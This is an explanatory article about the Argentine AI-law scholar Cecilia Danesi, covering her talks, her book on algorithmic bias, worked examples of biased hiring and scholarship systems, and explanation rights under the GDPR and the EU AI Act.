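# Cecilia Danesi's talks and interviews on AI law, algorithmic bias and the EU AI Act

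## Who Cecilia Danesi is and which talks are on record

Cecilia Celeste Danesi is an Argentine lawyer and academic who works on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She teaches at the University of Buenos Aires and at the Pontifical University of Salamanca in Spain, and she wrote *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The Empire of Algorithms", 2022), an introduction to the subject for general readers. She often argues that algorithms that rank, recommend and decide things about people can treat some groups worse than others without anyone noticing. She thinks the law should require explanations, audits and human control. She has made this case to students, parliamentarians, journalists and podcast listeners, mostly in the Spanish-speaking world.

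### From liability law to algorithmic bias

Danesi has a law degree from Buenos Aires, a master's in tort law from the University of Girona, and a doctorate in consumer law and AI from the universities of Perugia and Salamanca. Her short CV in *Trabajo de Fin de Máster*, a course guide from the Pontifical University of Salamanca (UPSA), doesn't give dates for these degrees. By her own account, she first came to AI during her master's, through tort law, which decides who pays when one party harms another. "I have a clear memory of what impacted me the most: algorithmic bias," she told the Irish technology news site Silicon Republic in *Abstract, ubiquitous and opaque* (2023). She said this was why she chose to specialise in AI, gender equality and human rights.

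She does not explain the move in the interview, but it makes sense given how tort law works. A claim for damages normally needs a victim who knows about the harm, can identify who caused it and can prove the link. A cyclist hit by a driverless car can usually do this, even if lawyers then argue over whether the manufacturer or the owner should pay. But a woman whose job application is placed at the bottom of an automated ranking sees only the rejection. To know that the system had wronged her, she would have to see how it ranked everybody else. Compensation is a weak remedy for that sort of harm, and Danesi seems to agree. At a later round table in Valencia she asked for "prevention, not sanctions", as Marta Rojo of the Spanish news agency EFE reported.

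Her doctorate in consumer law is consistent with this. Consumer law assumes that the buyer knows less than the seller, and one of its standard remedies is to make the seller disclose what it knows. Demanding an explanation from a company that runs an automated system closely resembles that remedy.

### Posts in Buenos Aires and Salamanca

Silicon Republic credits Danesi with founding the first module on AI and law at the University of Buenos Aires. So does *Cecilia Celeste Danesi*, a 2022 profile that the software company Globant published for its women's awards. Both probably got this from Danesi herself, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. She is also deputy director of the university's postgraduate programme in AI and law; a flyer from IALAB, the university's AI laboratory, lists her in that post and Juan Gustavo Corvalán as director. She also edits a journal on AI, emerging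 technologies and law, and UPSA lists her as a visiting professor at Oxford.

In Salamanca, she co-directs a master's degree in the ethical governance of AI with Jesús Manuel Conderana, a historian of philosophy who works on Aristotle and virtue ethics. UPSA's brochure, *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial*, describes a year-long online course in Spanish that has 25 places and costs 4,140 euros. Its units cover the philosophy of technology; large technology companies and human rights; digital violence and generative AI; and digital rights and algorithmic audits. An algorithmic audit is a structured check of a system's data, design and results for error, bias or breach of law. The university lists "auditor of algorithms" as a possible career for graduates, so the degree is partly an attempt to train the people Danesi's proposals would need.

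Salamanca has two universities, and press reports tend to confuse them. Silicon Republic places Danesi's research institute, which studies Europe and human rights, at the old public University of Salamanca. The organisers of a 2023 parliamentary panel placed it at the Pontifical University, which is Catholic. She has links to both, since her doctorate is a joint degree involving the public university, where she has also been a visiting professor.

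Outside the universities, Danesi belongs to Women4Ethical AI, a platform that UNESCO set up to support governments and companies. According to the podcast Teaching Python, which had her as a guest, the platform aims to make algorithms and data non-discriminatory and to bring more girls, women and under-represented groups into AI work. UPSA also lists her membership of an expert group on digital policy at the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, and her work with the United Nations Development Programme. She has consulted for the European Commission and for ParlAmericas, an Ottawa-based body of the 35 national legislatures of the Americas and the Caribbean. Both roles also appear in *Cecilia Celeste Danesi*, a short Eurolatinstudies profile. She wrote a chapter on the United Nations and the situation in Latin America for *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia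 Artificial*, a volume from the intergovernmental Latin American and Caribbean Economic System (SELA).

Danesi also advises several technology companies, according to Globant, which doesn't name them. Readers should know this, although it doesn't discredit an argument for regulating such companies.

### Talks and interviews

Danesi's earliest talk on record is most likely a TEDx talk on algorithmic bias, given in 2022 or before, since Globant already knew of it then. Globant's profile introduces her as a "Ted Talk Speaker about algorithmic bias", and UPSA's brochure calls her a "Conferencista TEDx". TED runs its own conferences, while local organisers stage TEDx events under licence from it, but both labels probably refer to the same talk. Neither profile gives its title, event or date, or describes any of its arguments or examples.

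Danesi's talks are better documented from 2023. On 15 June 2023, she sat on an online panel on AI and digital rights for more than 90 legislators, parliamentary staff, academics and officials of international organisations from 19 countries. Her fellow panellists were the Chilean senator Kenneth Pugh and Washington Abdala, Uruguay's ambassador to the Organization of American States, according to ParlAmericas' press release *Intercambio parlamentario virtual sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales* (2023). The organisers launched a working group of parliamentarians at the meeting to draft proposals on digital governance. They also published the meeting's conclusions, including that regulation need not stifle innovation, but these should not be attributed to Danesi. The press release quotes Pugh and two other legislators, but not her.

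The same month, Danesi spoke in Spain at the Schools for Female Leadership in the Digital Age, a programme that the Chinese technology company Huawei runs for young women. She appeared in conversation with Aleksandra Przegalinska, an AI researcher at Kozminski University in Warsaw. "Most people are not aware that we are living in an empire of algorithms," Danesi said in a clip that Huawei posted as *Talking AI and algorithms in Spain* (2023). The Valencia round table, on women's role in the future of Europe, took place at a Huawei-sponsored women's leadership school for students from across Europe. It was probably the same session, though Rojo's report is undated. Danesi spoke alongside Soulla Louca of the University of Nicosia, the Croatian ministerial adviser Tamara Tafra and Fanny Benedetti, formerly head of UN Women France. Huawei chose the setting and decided which sentences to publish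 in its clip. Rojo wrote for a news agency and had no such reason to be selective, but the English text of the report looks like a translation from Spanish, so its gist is more reliable than its exact wording.

The Silicon Republic interview of 27 September 2023 is the best of these sources for Danesi's own wording. It quotes her at length on whether AI needs new law or a rereading of existing law, on explanations, on bias and on jobs. She dismissed the "ridiculous letters" that propose slowing AI's progress, presumably referring to the open letter from that spring in which the Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. She wants binding rules soon for systems already in use, but she does not expect anyone to stop the industry.

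On 16 December 2023 she was the guest on episode 122 of Teaching Python. She and the hosts, Sean and Kelly, talked for 32 minutes about AI's place in society and teaching the next generation to use it ethically.

Danesi's lecture in Salamanca bears most directly on European law. Its title was "La gobernanza ética de la Inteligencia Artificial desde la mirada del AI Act", or the ethical governance of AI seen through the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. She was scheduled for five o'clock on 18 April at a half-day conference, with an audience in the room and others online from universities in Ecuador. The programme, UPSA's *Inteligencia Artificial. Esperanzas e incertidumbres*, omits the year, but it was probably 2024. That date was Good Friday in 2025 and a Saturday in 2026, and the programme lists her as co-director of the master's, a title her hosts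 were not yet using to introduce her in 2023. In 2024, the lecture would have been about five weeks after the European Parliament approved the Act.

The latest entry is the master's summer school in Salamanca, from 29 June to 3 July 2026. UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) lists Danesi as moderating on four of the five days and teaching one workshop, on managing projects with AI. The programme also included Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO; Iban García del Blanco, a former member of the European Parliament who negotiated the AI Act; and speakers from Google, Telefónica and Huawei.

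The South American Business Forum, a conference that students in Buenos Aires organise, also hosted Danesi for an undated session called "The Empire of Algorithms". The session takes its title from her book, which suggests that it took place after the book came out. Agustín Ruibal's summary, which the forum posted under SABF's *Talks Cycle*, opens with two questions: how to keep what future generations learn relevant in a world that AI dominates, and where regulation should draw the line between allowing innovation and protecting citizens.

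Her own words are on record for only some of these occasions, and the pages that quote her are in English, although she works mainly in Spanish.

| Date | Occasion | Language of the source | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | TED or TEDx talk | English and Spanish profiles | A mention in Globant and UPSA |
| 15 June 2023 | Panel for legislators | Spanish | Summary of the meeting, with a link to a video, from ParlAmericas |
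| June 2023 | Conversation at Huawei's school | English | Two direct quotations in Huawei |
| Undated, probably June 2023 | Valencia round table | English | Several direct quotations in Rojo |
| 27 September 2023 | Press interview | English | Long direct quotations in Silicon Republic |
| 16 December 2023 | Podcast | English | Audio, with a short summary from Teaching Python |
| 18 April, probably 2024 | Salamanca lecture | Spanish | Title and programme from UPSA |
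| 29 June to 3 July 2026 | Summer school | Spanish | Titles and programme from UPSA |
| Undated | Student forum talk | English | Summary posted by SABF |

### The book and its basic terms

The Buenos Aires publisher Galerna released Danesi's 278-page *El imperio de los algoritmos* in 2022, with a subtitle about inclusive, ethical AI at the service of humanity. Danesi wrote it for people with no training in law or computing. In *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico*, a review for a Barcelona journal of international affairs, Sáenz Leandro (2024) described the book as friendly in style and deliberately introductory, with cases from public administrations in Latin America and elsewhere. The chapters start with basic concepts, then cover environmental costs, bias, social networks, surveillance and possible remedies. An appendix surveys AI regulation in the Ibero-American countries. Sáenz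 Leandro did not consider the book pessimistic, since it ends with ways people can reduce bias and keep control, but did find gaps, such as how Latin Americans resist these technologies or adapt them to their own purposes. This description of the book's contents comes from the review and does not use Danesi's own wording.

Its first chapter explains three terms that the rest of her argument depends on. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns inputs into a result. For example, a bank clerk could follow one on paper by approving a loan if the applicant earns above a certain sum and has missed no payments. Danesi often uses the word more loosely to mean a whole automated system that ranks, recommends or decides, together with the data it runs on. Her "empire" is made of algorithms in this broader sense.

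Machine learning means building a system by letting it find patterns in data instead of writing every rule by hand. Suppose the bank scores applicants with a simple formula:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments + w₃ × years in current job

A program, rather than anyone at the bank, sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. It starts with arbitrary values, compares the resulting scores with the known outcomes of thousands of past loans, and adjusts the weights to make the errors as small as it can. If the loan records reflect unfair decisions, the weights can reproduce them even if nobody wrote an unfair rule.

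Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum much like the one above and applies a simple function to it, and the result goes to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights. Its workings are hard to read because no single weight corresponds to a reason, whereas a person can see in the bank's formula that missed payments count against an applicant.

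Bias and discrimination are also different, though everyday speech treats them as one thing. Algorithmic bias means that a system's results systematically favour or disadvantage a group of people. For example, a recruitment filter might receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications and pass 300 of the men and 200 of the women. Those results are biased, whatever the cause. Algorithmic discrimination is bias that treats people worse in a way the law forbids, and a court has to look beyond the numbers to establish it. If the filter marks women down for being women, European law treats that as direct discrimination, which an employer can almost never justify. If it rewards unbroken years of employment, the rule is neutral on its face but disadvantages women more, and the employer may still defend it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve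 a legitimate aim. A delivery app that gives worse estimates to people in the countryside is biased against them, but this usually isn't discrimination, because most legal systems don't treat living in the countryside as a protected trait.

Danesi uses "bias" even more broadly. When she said in Valencia that technology can embody "absolutely all biases we humans have", she meant the prejudices of the people who make it, which can cause skewed results but are distinct from them. A programmer's prejudice doesn't always skew a system's results, and the data can skew them badly even when the programmer is fair-minded.

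## How algorithms influence and discriminate without being seen

The "empire" in Danesi's title consists mostly of systems that few people think of as artificial intelligence. According to Sáenz Leandro, her book distinguishes "visible" AI, such as autonomous weapons, from "invisible" AI, the automated decision systems inside online platforms. People argue about armed drones because they can picture them, but they rarely picture the programs that choose which posts, flats or job adverts they see.

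In Teaching Python's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Danesi said her two main worries about AI were that it is invisible and that one biased system can make far more decisions than any biased person. She also recalled that people used to ask her what law had to do with AI, and that ChatGPT changed this. Chatbots have made one kind of AI very visible, but rankings are still as hard to see as before.

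A social media feed shows what she means. The platform gathers recent posts and estimates how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each one. It combines the estimates in a weighted sum, as in the bank's loan formula, and sorts the posts by the result, but the user sees only the final order. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply 13.5. A post that provokes quarrels can therefore outrank one that many people would enjoy without replying.

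Danesi's claim that most people don't notice such systems has some support. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 study, more than half did not know that the site filtered their feed. In Gran, Booth and Bucher's survey of Norwegians, *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021), about six in ten respondents reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Awareness has probably risen since then.

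### Do algorithms govern daily decisions?

Danesi made a much stronger claim in the clip that Huawei published in June 2023: "most of the decisions that we make are manipulated, are influenced, by AI". She was speaking in her second language and may have meant "influenced" to correct "manipulated". Influence is the broader term and covers anything that changes the odds of a choice, such as a supermarket putting the bread at the back. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reserve "manipulation" for hidden influence that undermines a person's ability to decide, usually by exploiting a weakness. By that definition, a hotel website manipulates its customers when it invents a "last room" to hurry them, but a spam filter, though just as hidden, isn't manipulative because it exploits nobody.

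Nobody has measured what share of people's decisions AI influences, so the claim that it influences most of them is a guess, though it may be a good one for some choices. Netflix's Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt estimated in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed there. The figure is Netflix's own, and some viewers would have found the same films anyway.

Experiments give a better idea of how much an algorithm influences people, and most of the large ones concern politics. Sáenz Leandro notes that Danesi's book covers Facebook's election experiments. In the best known, Bond, Fariss, Jones and colleagues (2012) showed about 60 million Americans an election-day message with the faces of friends who said they had voted. These users were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The researchers estimated that the messages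 produced some 340,000 extra votes, most of them indirectly, through friends.

Later experiments altered the feed itself. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some of roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed. These people spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. After three months, however, their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its algorithm during the study, so the comparison group's feed was not quite Meta's normal one.

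The newest results give Danesi more support. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Increasing or reducing the hostile partisan content people saw changed their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. For instance, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues Republicans stressed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the activist accounts it had led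 them to. This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect, since their volunteers had used Meta's algorithm for years before leaving it.

Feed algorithms, then, have a large effect on what people look at and a small but sometimes lasting effect on what they think, so "influenced" is a fair word for much of online life. Calling it "manipulated" would require evidence about each system, and none of these studies supports a claim about "most of the decisions that we make".

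Sáenz Leandro found a gap in the book's treatment of how users resist such systems. He points to research on "algorithmic resistance" by Emiliano Treré and Tiziano Bonini, and to work by Ignacio Siles and Edgar Gómez-Cruz on "mutual domestication", in which users and platforms shape each other. Siles's book *Living with Algorithms* (2023) studies Latin American users of Netflix, Spotify and TikTok. According to a summary from the University of Texas at Austin's information school, Siles found that these users sometimes follow the algorithms, sometimes resist them and sometimes do both at once.

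This is a good objection to the idea of an all-powerful feed, but people can resist a feed because they see its output all day and can experiment with it. Someone who skips every football clip will soon learn whether the clips stop. A job applicant who gets one rejection has nothing to experiment with. Danesi's argument from invisibility is therefore stronger for hiring, credit and benefits than for social media, which she used to illustrate it.

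### The P.E.A. formula

Danesi sorts bias by where it enters to explain how such systems come to treat groups unequally. She calls this the P.E.A. formula, after the Spanish words for programmer (*programador*), training (*entrenamiento*) and learning (*aprendizaje*). Sáenz Leandro considers it one of the best things in the book, though he lists the three labels in his review without her examples. In her interviews, she gives an example for training and one that fits the programmer.

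Programmers can introduce bias through the rules they write and the facts they let a system use. Danesi told Silicon Republic that if race is the variable that decides who gets a university scholarship, anyone can see that the system discriminates. She was discussing explanations, not her formula, but the example is relevant here because somebody must have put that variable in the system. Deleting it may not be enough. In many cities people of different races live in different districts, so a postcode can act as a proxy variable, a seemingly neutral fact that stands in for a protected trait.

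Danesi uses Amazon's recruitment software as an example of how training can cause bias. She told Teaching Python that it gave women's CVs lower scores because it had learned from ten years in which only men reached the company's senior posts. Jeffrey Dastin, who broke the story for Reuters in 2018, gave a slightly different account. He reported that the software had learned from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men, and that it marked down those containing the word "women's", such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case clearly shows how old data can skew a new system, but it isn't a documented case of women losing jobs. Ekos Negocios, a business magazine, reported a similar warning from the United Nations Development Programme that hiring and credit algorithms in Latin America tend to reflect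 the historical biases of those markets.

"Learning" is the least clear of the labels, because training a system already means making it learn. It is best read as covering what a system learns from its users after release. The standard example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though there is no sign that Danesi used it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to post racist abuse. According to an account from UNAM, Mexico's national university, the developers had left out the usual lists of forbidden words, so nothing limited what Tay learned.

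### One job, three sources of bias

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a warehouse company for supervisor jobs, and 40 people in each group could do the work well. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A perfect system would interview those 40 men and 40 women.

On a manager's instructions, the programmer first adds a rule that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. Ten of the men and 30 of the women have had such a gap, often to look after children. Gaps are no rarer among good candidates than bad ones. The rule leaves 36 of the 40 good men and 28 of the 40 good women.

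The company also trained the system on its past supervisors, nearly all of them men who had always worked full time. The system learned to mark down part-time work, so another seven women miss out on interviews. It also keeps learning from recruiters' clicks, treating each one as a sign of quality. Recruiters mostly open the profiles at the top of the list, where men dominate, so men's profiles get most of the clicks and rise further. When a similar group applies the following year, three more women fall below the pass mark.

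| Source of bias added | Good men interviewed | Good women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Programmer: rule against career breaks | 36 | 28 |
| Training: records of past supervisors | 36 | 21 |
| Learning: recruiters' clicks | 36 | 18 |

The women's interview rate ends up at half the men's. The ratio alone doesn't determine whether this is unlawful. Under a rule of thumb in United States guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The career-break rule alone would produce a ratio of 28 to 36, or 78%, just below that threshold.

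European law sets no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. Directive 2006/54, on equal treatment of men and women at work, refers only to a "particular disadvantage" for one sex. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition. The court doubted that this gap was large enough, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords later decided that the gap did count, but upheld the rule because the government had justified it.

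The gap is wider in the warehouse, where 90% of men and 70% of women satisfy the rule on career breaks. A rejected woman who could prove those figures would probably shift the burden of proof to the company. The company might reply that supervisors need up-to-date knowledge of safety rules. That is a legitimate aim, but a short test would achieve it with less harm to women, so the rule would probably be unlawful indirect discrimination. If the company could show that no milder rule would work, the rule would be lawful despite the gap.

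The penalty for part-time work is harder to defend if the company doesn't know that its system applies one. In *Danfoss* (1989), the same court held that if a worker shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large group, an employer with a wholly opaque pay system must prove that the system does not discriminate. This reasoning seems to carry over to opaque hiring software, but the figures can be hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer. Danesi's point about invisibility therefore matters legally, because an applicant may never get far enough to use the law against indirect discrimination, even though that law is fairly demanding.

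### A wrong target with accurate data

The P.E.A. formula has no obvious place for the choice of what a system should predict. In the example of the 40 good men and 40 good women, the company could drop the career-break rule, the old records and the clicks, and instead ask for applicants who are likely to stay for two years. Its records correctly show that women leave sooner, because the company gives parents no say over their shifts. A system that predicts this accurately will prefer men without misjudging anyone's ability.

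The best-known real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software gave patients a risk score based on their predicted medical costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Among patients the software would have enrolled automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

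The researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of those patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. More representative records would not have helped much, because the original records were accurate about cost and the mistake was choosing to predict cost.

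Danesi told Teaching Python that algorithmic bias, in the technical sense, is something like a mistake or a bad prediction. The hospital software doesn't fit that definition well, because it made good predictions of the wrong thing. She does seem open to this point. She agreed completely when her host, Sean Tibor, suggested that Amazon's bias might lie in how people had framed the problem before any algorithm existed.

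Adding a fourth letter for the target would be more useful than stretching "programmer" to cover everyone who decides what a system is for. In a hospital or a warehouse, that person is usually a manager, who would not get the human rights training that Danesi wants for programmers.

### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now give CVs to a general-purpose language model built by another company. Danesi told Teaching Python that bias is a bigger problem in ChatGPT than in Amazon's tool, because nobody can control such a huge amount of training data. She expected these models to reproduce society's prejudices. In *Inteligencia artificial y derechos humanos de las mujeres y las niñas*, Estrada Tanck (2026) likewise writes that women face biased results from hiring and credit algorithms.

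Recent measurements do find bias, but often in the other direction. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the candidates' apparent race and gender at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the score gaps between groups. The models scored women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower than comparable candidates. If employers used a pass mark, these gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

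Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they made the task more like real recruitment by adding details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably solve the problem, but altering their internal representations of race and gender kept the gaps below 2.5%.

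Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures are out of date. The results are still evidence against the view that a model just repeats the prejudices in its data, because old employment records would be unlikely to make it favour women. The preference may come from developers' later efforts to correct their models, although neither study establishes this. European law protects men from sex discrimination too, so favouring women is no defence.

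Karvonen and Marks also found a source of bias that fits the P.E.A. formula poorly. An employer who adds a paragraph about company culture can change who gets an interview without programming the model, training it or teaching it anything lasting. The employer can check for this fairly cheaply by changing only the names on a few hundred CVs and comparing the scores, but a rejected applicant cannot run that test.

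## Explanations, audits and human control

Danesi's first answer to discrimination that people cannot see is to give them an explanation. In a 2023 interview with Silicon Republic, she argued that because some systems, including deep learning, are "opaque", society has to decide where it wants explainable technology and where it will accept the unexplainable kind. Where it does want explanations, she said, nobody needs the algorithm's mathematical formula, only "what the variables and weights of the algorithm are". In her view, this disclosure should not conflict with intellectual property law because the formula stays private.

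She did not say which areas should be closed to opaque systems. A reasonable test is whether anyone can check the results without an explanation. A hospital can compare a program's readings of thousands of scans with later biopsies, so it can find out whether the program works without knowing how it works. A university never learns how the students it turned down for a scholarship would have done with one, so it has a greater need for an explanation.

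Requiring readable systems may also sacrifice little accuracy in decisions like these. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often predict as well as opaque ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as income and past payments. Lawmakers would still have to define opaque systems before banning them, and Páez points out in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático* (2025) that there is no standard definition of a transparent algorithm. The EU AI Act does not ban opaque systems from hiring or credit, but Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the results.

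### The scholarship example

Danesi's example of a useful disclosure is a university scholarship that depends on race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B compete for 50 scholarships. In each group, and in each part of the city, half the applicants have an exam mark of 80 and half have 70. The system adds ten points to every group A applicant's mark and awards a scholarship to anyone who reaches 85. All 50 scholarships go to the stronger applicants in group A, whose marks rise to 90, while nobody in group B has more than 80. Anyone who saw that the system added ten points for group A would know what was wrong.

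Now the university deletes race from the data. The system, trained on past winners, instead gives the ten points to postcodes in the north of the city, where 80 of group A's applicants live but only 20 of group B's. Half of these applicants in each group have the higher mark, so 40 students from group A and ten from group B win scholarships. If only marks counted, 100 students would tie for the 50 scholarships, and a draw would give each group about 25.

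| What earns ten extra points | Winners from group A | Winners from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging to group A | 50 | 0 |
| Living in the north | 40 | 10 |
| Nothing (a draw among those with 80) | about 25 | about 25 |

The university can now disclose its variables and weights in full without mentioning race. A rejected student from the south may find the postcode bonus odd, but to recognise it as racial discrimination she would need to know where each group lives and which applicants succeeded. Deleting the postcode might not help if the system could use the applicant's school in the same way. Somebody has to compare the two groups' results, which requires knowing each applicant's race, and the university has deleted that information.

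Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new Article 4a that allows companies to process sensitive data such as race in exceptional cases, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### Why a deep network has no short list of weights

Danesi's request suits the scholarship system because each weight means the same thing for every applicant. In a deep network, the effect of a weight can vary between applicants. Suppose one unit in a bank's network computes 2 × missed payments − years in current job, outputs zero if the answer is negative, and makes the applicant look worse as its output rises. For someone with two missed payments and one year in the job, the output is 3, and a third missed payment raises it to 5. For someone with ten years in the job, the output is zero in both cases. Even within one unit, then, how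 much a missed payment counts depends on the applicant. The bank could publish every weight without helping its customers understand its decisions. When a language model reads CVs, there isn't even a list of variables to publish, because the input is text.

After a system makes a decision, engineers can estimate how much each input contributed to it. These estimates are probably the closest thing to what Danesi wants, but they can mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built systems that discriminated by race but were designed so that two popular estimation methods often attributed their decisions to harmless variables.

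Danesi's point about intellectual property is also weak. The bank's simple loan formula consists of its variables and weights, so a competitor who had them could copy the score. Disclosing them gives away the secret in just those cases where an applicant could use the information. Danesi may have meant something looser, such as a ranking of which facts matter most. That would protect the company better, but applicants could not use it to check their own results.

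### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since dealt with much the same question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The explanation may not have been true of the assessment behind the refusal, because the information she received showed very good credit, while the operator had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

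At the other extreme, an expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to hand over the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

Like Danesi, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a formula the wrong thing to give people, but for a different reason. She was worried about intellectual property, whereas the judges held that a complex formula is not intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in terms that let the person understand which of her data it used. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

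That kind of answer works for a deep network, since the company only has to rerun the system with altered inputs. It also lets the company choose which alteration to report. The university could truthfully tell a student from the south with a mark of 80 that she would have won if she lived in the north. It could also tell her only that she would have won with a mark of 85, which is true but doesn't reveal that her postcode affected the decision.

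The ruling handles secrecy better than Danesi's proposal does. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its calculation logic and exact data sources were trade secrets, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The judges held that a company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. They also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge can therefore examine the formula, including its weights, even if the applicant cannot, so the request does not have to be limited in advance to avoid a conflict.

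### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act's right is wider in this respect. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of listed high-risk system, so it can apply even when a recruiter or official approves the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text does not mention variables or weights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions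 effectively. The judges gave the GDPR right the same purpose.

The scholarship Danesi mentions might not qualify as a high-risk use. The Act lists admission and the assessment of students among the high-risk uses in education, but not scholarships. A student who could not attend without the money might argue that the award determines her access to university, but the university would reply that it had already admitted her.

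It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left that date unchanged. But the same amendments postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk to December 2027.

Elsewhere, the Act comes closer to Danesi's list. Providers' technical documentation must describe what a system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters", according to the text in Osborne Clarke. But this documentation is for regulators, and rejected applicants have no right to see it. Danesi moved in the same direction in T20 Brasil's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2024 policy brief for the G20 written with Mario Torres Jarrín, which stresses knowing algorithms' "objectives and variables". Disclosing objectives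 is more useful than disclosing weights. Anyone told the objective of the American hospital software would have learned that it predicted cost, not illness.

### Awareness and training

Danesi told Silicon Republic that preventing bias also requires audits of high-risk systems, public awareness of how AI affects human rights, and compulsory training for programmers in human rights, gender equality and diversity.

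Awareness matters because a right to explanation is useless to someone who does not think to ask for one. But awareness would not have shown the women in the warehouse example how the system ranked them. The Act does little for public awareness, because its duty to promote "AI literacy" covers only companies' staff and others who operate systems for them. The 2026 amendments also weakened that duty. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it and need not guarantee any particular level.

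That duty also does not require programmers to study human rights or gender equality. The most relevant experiment suggests that such courses might not change much. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's performance in maths, under randomly assigned conditions. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. They did not test a course in human rights, so Danesi could still be right about its value. But the result suggests that programmers would gain more from learning to find faults in their data than from examining their own attitudes.

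### Outside audits and self-assessment

An audit can find problems that an explanation to one person misses. For example, an auditor of the scholarship system would compare the 40 winners from group A with the ten from group B.

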